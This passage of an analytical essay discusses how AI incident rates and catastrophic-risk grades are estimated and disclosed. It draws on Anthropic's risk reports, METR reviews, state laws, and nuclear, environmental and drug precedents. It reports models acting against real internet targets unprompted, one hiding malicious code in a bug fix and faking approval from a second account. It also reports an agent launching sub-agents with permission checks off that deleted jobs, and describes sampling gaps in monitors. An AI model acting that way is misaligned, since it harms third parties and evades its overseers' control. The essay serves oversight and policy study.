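The databases lack exposure figures mainly because they depend on news reports, and journalists have no reason to report the millions of conversations in which nothing goes wrong. The companies know how much people use their systems, but they rarely publish usage figures that can be matched to a particular harm. News reports often don't even identify the system. Hugging Face, for example, announced the attack before anyone knew whose model was behind it.

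To turn a count into a rate, an analyst needs three numbers:

rate = *R* / (*s* × *E*),

where *R* is the number of incidents on record, *s* is the share of real incidents that get recorded and *E* is the exposure. All three have to cover the same kind of harm, the same systems and the same period.

The share *s* is the hardest to estimate, but comparing two databases can give a rough figure. Suppose one lists 60 incidents in a year, another lists 40, and 12 appear in both. The second database contains 12 of the first one's 60, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, its 40 imply a total of about 200, and the first database's share is 60 out of 200, or 30%. With an exposure of 100 billion conversations, the rate is 60 / (0.3 × 100 billion), or two incidents per billion conversations.

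This estimate assumes that the databases find incidents independently. Both rely heavily on news reports, so they probably miss many of the same incidents, and the true rate would be higher than the estimate. The share of incidents that get recorded, *s*, also changes over time. If journalists become more interested in AI and *s* doubles, the number of recorded incidents will double without any increase in harm.

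Exposure figures have to come from the companies, and using the wrong one can be very misleading. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. All four incidents involved seven runs among the 481 million records in its wider search, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower, although it includes one more attack, because most of those records had nothing to do with hacking. The useful rate would divide the number of attacks by the number of runs in which a model had both instructions to hack something and a working internet connection.

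## What AI companies publish now and what the law requires

Most of what outsiders know about incidents inside AI companies comes from the companies' own documents. Some contain numerical estimates of frequency, such as OpenAI's predicted rates of harassment, but those cover fairly common misbehaviour. The companies mostly describe the risk of catastrophe in words such as "low".

### How Anthropic reaches a grade

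Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* was the company's first risk report under the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules. A risk report covers all of a company's models, including those that only its staff can use, and their safeguards, whereas a system card describes one model. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months.

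The February report graded four risks. Anthropic rated the risk from AI that automates research "very low". It rated sabotage by its own models, and help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, "very low but not negligible". It rated help with new kinds of such weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. For each risk, Anthropic considered both how much the company adds to the danger from other developers and how great the danger would be if every developer behaved as it does. A reckless company could do well on the first measure if its rivals were equally reckless, but it would still do badly on the second.

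The most formal argument in Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report: August 2026* concerns sabotage, which Anthropic now calls "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Misalignment here means that a model's output is shaped by internal processing that a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, so honest mistakes do not count.

Anthropic divides the risk into three parts. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to think exists, such as taking reckless steps to finish a task. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect the model's behaviour across a broad range of situations, so testers would have many chances to see it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular situations, which testers might never create. For each part,

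risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that precautions fail to prevent.

The total is the sum of the three products. Anthropic fills in the factors with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Effect of precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low | Likely to mitigate it |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | Not graded | Somewhat likely to mitigate it |
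| Unknown, context-dependent | Graded together with harm | Low | Likely to mitigate it |

This risk model is like the one for cybercrime, but it has no numbers to multiply. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 0.1% and thinks precautions would fail to prevent 20% of the harm from pervasive misalignment. Another takes it to mean 2% and thinks precautions would fail to prevent 40%. Both could say they agree with Anthropic, but the first would multiply the harm by 0.0002 and the second by 0.008, which is 40 times as much.

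The overall argument depends on three further claims. The first is that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning they could not secretly undermine the tests and monitors Anthropic relies on. The second is that it is enough to examine eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself to outside computers. The third is that the risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

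The first of these claims is the most important because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Anthropic has not seen severe pervasive misalignment in its models, but that is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it. The factors in the table are therefore far from independent, and a single mistake about what models can conceal would raise several of them at once.

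### How much the monitors see

Anthropic argues that precautions would work mainly because a model would have to try something harmful many times, and staff would catch at least one attempt. Whether staff would catch one depends on how much of the models' work anyone checks.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, lists how much two automated monitors cover. One reads the models' extended reasoning in all work through the most common agent software and in 5% of other work with tools. The second also reads the prompts. It samples 25% of potentially consequential actions by the common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal work with tools.

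If attempts are independent and a monitor samples 5% of them, it has a 95% chance of reading at least one after a model makes 59 attempts. At 0.2%, that would take about 1,500 attempts. The monitor would still have to recognise the attempt as harmful. A second stage removes false alarms so that researchers can review about 50 cases a week by hand. Mowshowitz notes that in two cases this stage also discarded most of the real problems.

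The August report describes one incident that automated monitoring missed entirely. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. The monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the extra agents, so staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

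Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that account. Readers can learn more from it than from the grade, because it describes a specific gap and someone can check whether that gap has been closed.

### Why "very low" became "low"

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its grade for misalignment because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The main one happened at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. It had removed their normal safeguards and deliberately given them internet access. In ten of the runs (8%), a model acted against real targets on the internet without being told to.

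The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious one, the model tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. It hid the code inside a real bug fix, then used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change.

Anthropic published its report before reading the records of these runs. It still raised the grade, while maintaining that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", so the increase was a precaution and did not come from changing any factor in the formula. A reader therefore can't tell which factors the incident made Anthropic doubt.

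Mowshowitz points out a simpler reason why "very low" could not have been right. Anthropic grades the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which is one part of the total risk, as "low". A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so if the words mean the same thing throughout, the total risk was at least "low" before the incident.

Anthropic also revised an earlier risk rating. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting had switched off the filters that block dangerous biological answers for the contractors who rate its models' replies. The setting affected about 50,000 people and roughly 133 million exchanges, and it also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*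 notes that the company nevertheless retroactively raised its February rating for the risk from known weapons, from "very low" to "low".

When Anthropic issued the February grade, the filters had been off for about nine months, and the people writing the report did not know. Ord and colleagues' formula applies here because the grade covered only the case in which the safeguards worked as described. It needed an allowance for the chance that they did not.

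### Whether any grade means a number

Anthropic has not published a probability or range of probabilities for "very low" or "low". In February it explained the likelihood of sabotage with two examples. Sabotage would be "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people checked everything, and "highly plausible" if models worked with as little supervision as senior engineers. On automated research, the August report says, "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood".

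The February report does quantify the size of the harm. Anthropic prioritizes sabotage that could raise the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 50% in relative terms. Anthropic does not give the starting probability, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 1.5% or from 10% to 15%.

Without numbers, it is hard to follow the grades over time. In April 2026 Anthropic described the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the risk had risen while the grade stayed the same. The summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (2026) at first gave the alignment risk as "low", although the body of the document had "very low". The company corrected the summary on 25 June, and seven weeks later it raised the grade to "low" after all. If "low" had meant, say, between 0.1% and 1% a year, readers would have known how large a mistake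 the first version contained. (People differ widely in how they interpret such words, as experiments have found.)

The grades also cover only catastrophes. Anthropic writes that it considers other risks important and addresses them elsewhere, but the risk reports have no chapter on sycophancy, emotional reliance or hacking, although hacking incidents caused the main change of grade in August.

### What outside reviewers found

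METR has reviewed parts of both reports. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the February report, in which Anthropic argued that this risk was very low. METR did not think the section adequately supported that conclusion. METR published an original and an updated version of the review because Anthropic planned to change its text in response. The outside review was useful because readers who saw only the risk rating would not have known that the argument for it was weak.

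In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. These changes did not affect its conclusions. Even so, readers have to consider that a harsher review might never have appeared.

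METR had much more access for its November review of automated research. Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

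In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

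METR seems right about this. If the central estimate is just below 2 and the errors are symmetrical, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is a little under half. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which reduces the chance somewhat. But "not yet" suggests that the chance is close to zero. A sentence such as "we think there is a 35% chance that we have crossed the threshold" would have been shorter than the explanation and much harder to misread. (The 35% is only an illustration, since Anthropic has not published a figure.)

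Readers can't settle the matter from METR's evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

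His concern about helping competitors go faster is a much better reason to redact research methods than to redact probabilities. A competitor could learn a lot from a description of how Anthropic uses AI to design experiments, but very little from Anthropic's estimate of the chance that it has passed its own threshold.

Anthropic also redacted parts of the August report for security. The report lists ten controls that protect model weights from theft and says that six have caveats, but it omits the caveats and does not identify the six. Anthropic also withheld some weaknesses in its monitoring, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. These redactions are easier to defend because the details would be directly useful to a thief or a misaligned model.

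METR's Frontier Risk Report in May covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Critics objected that it gave no probabilities. The objection is fair, because "plausibly" in the report could mean anything from a 5% chance to a 50% chance. But METR did state that, with exceptions it marked, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

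OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly grade what their models can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds of dangerous ability, "High" and "Critical", for subjects such as biology and hacking. The company's system cards report whether a new model has reached them and, if so, which safeguards apply. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" similarly.

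A threshold of this kind is easier to check than the word "low", because other people can run the same tests. But it leaves out how many people will try to misuse the model and how often the safeguards will stop them. Anthropic tries to include both, but has to rely more on judgement to do so.

Only OpenAI publishes frequencies, in the deployment simulations described earlier. These are rates per 100,000 replies for misbehaviour that is mostly not catastrophic. Anthropic gives an overall judgement of catastrophic risk without a number. Each company could copy the other's practice without much difficulty. Anthropic has enough conversations to run such simulations, and OpenAI's staff could estimate a probability range for a catastrophic harm as easily as the experts in the cyber model did.

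### Warnings to investors

Anthropic also described its risks to investors in a prospectus it filed in November 2026 to sell shares to the public. The prospectus has about 80 pages of risk factors, including the warnings about existential risk and unnoticed abilities mentioned earlier.

American securities rules require a prospectus to discuss the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. They discourage generic warnings and require a summary if the discussion is longer than 15 pages, but they do not require a probability for each risk.

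Lawyers still have to consider probability when they decide what to disclose. In *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 case about a possible merger, the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A 1% chance of losing half the company may therefore matter more to investors than a 50% chance of a small fine. The company has to make that judgement but doesn't have to publish the probability.

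A warning can also mislead if the harm has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet had told investors that its risks had not materially changed, although it had discovered a fault that exposed users' private data. An AI company that wrote "our models could gain unauthorised access to other organisations' systems" after its models had done so would face a similar legal risk.

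These rules protect people who buy shares, so if AI made phones more expensive for everyone, investors in an AI company might not need a warning.

Most warnings of this kind also contain little detail. A study of 9,821 annual reports by UK companies found that 41.2% of those for 2025 mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3%, or about one in ten of those that mentioned it, did so substantively. Companies have a legal incentive to mention every risk but almost no legal incentive to say which ones are likely. This is consistent with the many general sentences Allmendinger and colleagues found when they matched American filings to incidents.

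### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and a summary of their assessment whenever they release a new frontier model.

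The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The definition sets numerical thresholds for the harm, but not for how probable the harm must be for the risk to count as "material".

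The words "single incident" exclude harm that adds up across many separate incidents. If a chatbot encouraged 1,000 users to harm themselves in 1,000 separate conversations, the total harmed could be far above 50, but SB 53 would not require the developer to assess that risk because no single incident would pass the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

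| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| Is a numerical probability required? | No | No | No, though developers must estimate probability in some form |
| Who sees the assessment | The public gets a summary; the state gets summaries on internal use | The public gets the developer's framework; the state gets incident reports | The EU's AI Office gets a full report; the public may get a summary |
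| What developers may leave out in public | Trade secrets and details that threaten security or public safety | Similar material | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

The European code comes closest to requiring a probability. Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can express the result in words. The code's examples include a single score such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", and a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, so it could ask a developer to explain a rating such as "moderate".

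California also has a confidential channel, through which large developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. When they redact a published document, they have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

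SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This makes developers somewhat accountable for the assessments they publish, but the ban is easier to enforce against false factual claims than against risk ratings. A prosecutor could show that a developer's filters were off when it claimed they were running, but would find it much harder to show that a risk was not "low" when nobody had defined the word.

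Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors may be able to find lapses like the missing filters, which Anthropic took eleven months to notice, but they cannot check the calibration of a probability that a company never stated.

Anthropic's risk reports go further than these laws require. In February the company wrote that it handles SB 53's definitions and thresholds in separate compliance documents. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticism appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. The company could therefore shorten its most informative document,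 make it vaguer, or stop publishing it without necessarily breaking the law.

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would set federal rules for frontier developers and override significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz considers the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than a rival proposal, the Frontier Act. He doubts that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

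## What happened where other industries had to publish probabilities

No AI law yet requires a developer to publish a numerical probability of harm, but governments have asked for something similar in older industries. From 1979 to 1986, American agencies sometimes had to indicate how likely a project's worst outcome was. In 1975, the American nuclear regulator published the probability of a reactor meltdown. Drug companies in Europe print the frequency of side effects on the leaflet in the box. Researchers have since checked many of these predictions.

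### Environmental impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. If the effects could be significant, the agency publishes an environmental impact statement. An agency can describe a serious harm and still approve the project, because the law doesn't forbid harmful projects.

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the law, issued a rule for agencies that lacked essential information about a possible harm. An agency had to obtain the information unless the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how. If it went ahead without the information, it had to analyse the worst case and indicate how probable it was. For a new oil port, this could mean describing what would happen if a tanker lost its entire cargo.

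Agencies resented the time and expense. The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) concluded that the rule could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation", and replaced it after less than seven years. The concern about speculation is partly justified, because someone can always imagine a worse case. In 1983 the Council had proposed letting agencies ignore harms below some minimum probability, but it dropped the idea after critics said this would weaken the analysis of rare and severe harms.

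Under the 1986 rule, an agency no longer had to indicate a probability. It had to disclose that information was missing, explain why that information mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the effects using accepted methods. The rule still covered unlikely catastrophes if the evidence for them went beyond "pure conjecture".

One federal appeals court kept requiring worst-case analyses, including for a ski resort that the Forest Service wanted to allow in Washington State. The Supreme Court unanimously ended this in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), holding that the law requires neither a worst-case analysis nor a final, detailed plan for reducing the harm.

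The law has since been weakened further. According to the National Law Review's *Recent Years Have Seen Major Shifts to the NEPA Landscape* (2026), Congress limited reviews to "reasonably foreseeable" effects in 2023, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies about what to study. In January 2026 the Council finalized its repeal of all its regulations under the law. Most of the agencies that have written replacements have moved much of the content into non-binding guidance (National Law Review, *CEQ Formally Repeals NEPA Regulations Leading to a New Look for NEPA*, 2026). The law itself still requires agencies to assess effects, but Farber calls it "dramatically weakened" in *What's Left of NEPA?* (2026).

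Several audits have compared the predictions in impact statements with what happened. One checked 239 predictions from 29 American statements. Few were plainly wrong, and the auditor found even fewer effects that nobody had anticipated. But only 30% were close without qualification, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were too vague to be easily proved wrong, like a prediction that a dam "may cause some disturbance to fish".

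A British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 projects and could check only 488 of them. Of those, 79% were accurate or nearly accurate, so fewer than half of the 865 were shown to be roughly right.

Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, tested only numerical predictions that were specific enough to check, and found that their accuracy averaged 44%. The average was 33% where the effect was worse than predicted, which is when people most needed a warning, and 53% where it was as predicted or milder. Part of that gap exists because the second group includes any predictions that were exactly right.

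The law changed how agencies behave, though not always as its supporters hoped. Republicans and many Democrats now blame it for delaying major projects by years, according to the Associated Press' *White House completes plan to curb bedrock environmental law* (2026). Opponents of a project can sue over a poor impact statement. This may have encouraged agencies to make vague predictions, which are easier to defend in court, but the audits don't establish whether it did.

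### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972, the US government began a study of reactor accidents to help Congress decide whether to extend a law on insurance for nuclear accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, led about 60 people, who used the fault trees and event trees described earlier. No company was required to publish anything.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the probability of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors expected by 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. It put the chance that an accident at any of the 100 would kill 1,000 or more people at one in a million a year, about the same as the chance of a meteor doing so. The study estimated that its probabilities for deadly accidents were uncertain by a factor of five in either direction.

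The comparison with meteors counted only people who would die soon after the accident. Another table in the same summary described an accident that had a one in a million chance per reactor per year and would cause about 170 cancers a year for a few decades, or roughly 5,000 over 30 years. Across 100 reactors, the chance of such an accident is one in 10,000 a year, 100 times the probability in the meteor comparison.

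After complaints from Congress, the Commission asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found the method sound but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty, partly because it lacked data and could not quantify failures with a common cause. Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed about this.

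Lewis and colleagues also criticised the summary, which was by far the most widely read part. It did not adequately convey the uncertainty or the full consequences of an accident, and people had misused it in arguments about nuclear power.

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. It told its staff to send the critical review to everyone known to have received the study, and to include the review with any copies they distributed later. The Commission kept using the method, mainly to compare designs and decide which hazards deserved attention.

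Ten weeks later, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The study had identified small coolant leaks, disturbances that force a reactor to shut down, and human error as important dangers, and all three contributed to the accident. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission gave these findings too little weight in its research and rules. The study's ranking of dangers was therefore more useful than its estimate of the total risk, as is often true of risk models.

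### Predicted and actual reactor accidents

Some in the industry thought the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, though it accepted that the error bars were far too narrow. Later experience gives this argument little support. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) counts one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years at American water-cooled plants. The chance of at least one accident in that time would be about 17% if the true rate were one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, but 1.6% if the rate were 12 times lower.

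*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors worldwide in 15,247 reactor-years. The list includes three reactors at Fukushima and a French one where 50 kilograms of fuel melted in 1969. Rose and Sweeting (2016) put the rate of core-melt accidents at about half Raju's figure.

| Source of the rate | Reactor-years per accident |
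|---|---|
| Prediction in the 1975 study | 20,000 |
| Recent predictions for American plants | 10,000 to 250,000 |
| Manufacturers' predictions for two new designs | 1.4 million and 2 million |
| American experience | 3,840 |
| World experience, two estimates | 1,906 and 3,704 |

At a rate of one in 20,000, about 0.8 accidents would have been expected worldwide by the end of 2012, but there were eight. However, the 1975 study covered only American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. Siu and colleagues object that worldwide averages treat all reactors as identical and ignore safety improvements. Even within the United States, the predicted rate varies more than tenfold from plant to plant.

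Researchers also disagree about how much reactors have improved. Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign that the industry had learned from accidents. A study with a broader list of costly events, described in SGR's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, found that accidents became much less frequent after Chernobyl and that their rate then stayed about the same.

Raju concludes that the record rules out the manufacturers' tiny figures, even if safety has improved exponentially. This seems too strong for any particular new design, since accidents at old reactors can't show how often a new one will fail. But experience can't confirm the manufacturers' figures either. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a rate of one accident in 2 million reactor-years would take about 6 million reactor-years without an accident.

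One reason for doubt is that backups can fail together. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of Fukushima's 13 diesel generators at once. Raju points out that if each generator had an independent one in ten chance of failing in a year, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about one in 100 billion.

Regulators nevertheless use these models more than ever. Many countries require them for operating plants, and most countries in one survey require them for new plants. The median prediction for American plants is still about one core-damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years.

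### Side effects of medicines

In Europe, drug companies have to list a medicine's known side effects, grouped by frequency where possible. The European Commission's 2009 guideline on product information defines the groups:

| Frequency | People affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 |
| Common | From 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | From 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 |
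| Rare | From 1 in 10,000 to just under 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| Not known | The data do not allow an estimate |

The figures clearly refer to people who take the medicine, but patients often misjudge what words like "very common" mean. The figures usually count everyone who had the symptom during a trial, including people who would have had it anyway. If 12% of people taking a drug get headaches and 10% of people taking a dummy pill do, headaches count as a "very common" side effect, even though the drug causes only about one in six of them.

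Some side effects are discovered only after a drug is approved, when doctors report them. Since many cases go unreported, the guideline has companies use the trials to calculate an upper bound on the side effect's frequency, 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of people in the trials. If none of 3,600 people had the effect, the upper bound is one in 1,200, and the company should call the effect "rare".

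A leaflet can't give a frequency for a side effect that nobody has discovered. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years after approval. For 71 of them (32%), the FDA issued a new safety communication or added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, or the manufacturer withdrew the drug for safety reasons. There were 123 such events, including three withdrawals.

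One of the three was efalizumab, a psoriasis drug. By early 2009 doctors had confirmed three cases of a usually fatal brain infection among about 46,000 patients. At that rate, trials with 3,000 people would have had only about an 18% chance of including a case. The actual chance was lower, because the three infected patients had taken the drug for more than three years, much longer than most trials last.

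Problems were about twice as common among drugs the agency approved through its accelerated pathway, and among those it approved just before a deadline. Haste may not have caused the problems, since drugs for desperate patients may be riskier and also get approved faster. But the pattern is a reason to worry about AI companies that shorten their tests to beat a rival.

The 32% is a useful base rate for surprises after careful testing, and a rate like this could give some idea of the risk from harms nobody has named. It isn't the chance that the next AI model will cause serious harm. Some of the warnings concerned risks doctors already partly knew about, and most of the drugs stayed on sale because their benefits were worth the risk. Unnoticed side effects would make the true share higher.

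AI developers can test far more conversations than drug companies can test patients, but they rarely run long controlled trials that measure the effects on people. A chatbot also has many more uses than a drug. So for a major new kind of AI system, an estimate of about a third seems more likely to be too low than too high. It may be too high for a minor update, although a minor update did make GPT-4o sycophantic.

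### The Toxics Release Inventory

The best-known evidence that publication can change conduct comes from a rule about quantities, not probabilities. In 1986, after the Bhopal disaster, Congress required American factories to report their annual releases of each listed chemical. The government publishes each factory's figures in the Toxics Release Inventory.

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Reported releases fell by nearly half in the decade after 1989.

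It is much less clear how much publication contributed to that fall. Congress tightened the law on air pollution in 1990, and companies joined voluntary schemes to cut emissions. Some of the fall may not have happened, because factories estimate their own releases. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, found that air monitors did not always show the reductions factories reported.

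Factories also stop reporting a chemical when they use less than a set amount. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds, a factory that cuts its use from 10,100 to 9,900 pounds can reduce its reported releases to zero while polluting almost as much as before. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Publication probably reduced pollution, but by less than the reported decline.

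### Which duties were useful, and how AI differs

Publication was most useful when people could later show that a figure was wrong. Anyone can test a claim of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years by counting meltdowns and reactor-years, which isn't possible with a vague sentence in an impact statement or with Anthropic's "very low".

Someone also has to check the published estimates later. Drug companies must keep collecting reports of side effects and revise their leaflets, and the nuclear regulator circulated the criticism of its own study. The environmental law generally did not require agencies to check whether their predictions had come true, so a few academics did that work.

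The worst-case rule would probably work even worse for AI than it did for oil ports. A tanker can spill no more than the oil it carries, but the harm from a general-purpose model has no such obvious limit. Requiring a probability range for each harm on an agreed list would be more practical. If every company used the same definitions, readers could also compare companies, as investors compared polluters.

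AI changes much faster than reactors or medicines. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in about seven months. Among the drugs that developed a safety problem, the median time from approval to the first problem was 4.2 years, and only about a quarter of the problems appeared within 2.5 years. If harms from AI took as long to emerge, developers would have replaced most models before anyone noticed the harms, though some, such as sycophancy, appear much faster.

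The range of uses also makes old figures less informative. A medicine has approved uses and a recommended dose, so next year's patients will mostly resemble this year's, but people keep finding new uses for a chatbot.

The lack of exposure data is the easiest of these problems to solve. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the number of reactor-years, but according to Raju it keeps no comprehensive record of core-damage accidents, so researchers have to compile their own. For AI, the missing data is exposure, which companies could supply by publishing how many conversations and hours of agent work each model handles, broken down by type of use.

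## Experiments on how people respond to published probabilities

Psychologists have tested how readers interpret climate reports, official statistics, headlines about AI, and the frequency words in European medicine leaflets. In most of these experiments, people read a short text and answered questions about it, so the answers are better evidence of what they understood than of what they would do.

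### Words and numbers

Berry, Raynor and Knapp asked more than 750 people to estimate the chance of a side effect from a description (*Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients*, 2002). The official terms for risk, such as "common" and "rare", led people to grossly overestimate it. Knapp, Raynor and Berry then randomly assigned 120 people taking cholesterol drugs to read either these terms or numbers (*Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients*, 2004). Patients who read that constipation was "common" estimated their chance of getting it at 34% on average, compared with 8% for those who read a number. For pancreatitis, a "rare" side effect, the averages were 18% and 2%.

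The numbers helped a lot, but even 2% is 20 times the official maximum of 0.1% for "rare". A few very high answers can raise an average, but the mistakes were also widespread. In another British study, only 7 of 180 people gave estimates for "common" and "rare" that fell within the official ranges.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research, defines the probability terms in its reports. "Very likely" means above 90%, and "unlikely" means below 33%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes an experiment that collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. One group had the IPCC's table of definitions. The other saw the range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater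 than 90%)".

In every country, people interpreted the words as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most thought "very likely" meant around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Putting the numerical range beside each word doubled the share of correct answers for the most extreme words, though participants could copy a number they had just read. The group that saw the words without ranges beside them also had the definitions, so defining a word once in a separate table is apparently not enough.

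Budescu also proposes redefining the words to match ordinary usage. About 40% of Australian and British interpretations matched definitions based on Americans' answers, compared with 26% for the IPCC's definitions. Some of this gain comes from widening the ranges for the extreme words, which makes them easier to match. Wider ranges would be little use for AI catastrophes, because no everyday word distinguishes one in 1,000 from one in a million.

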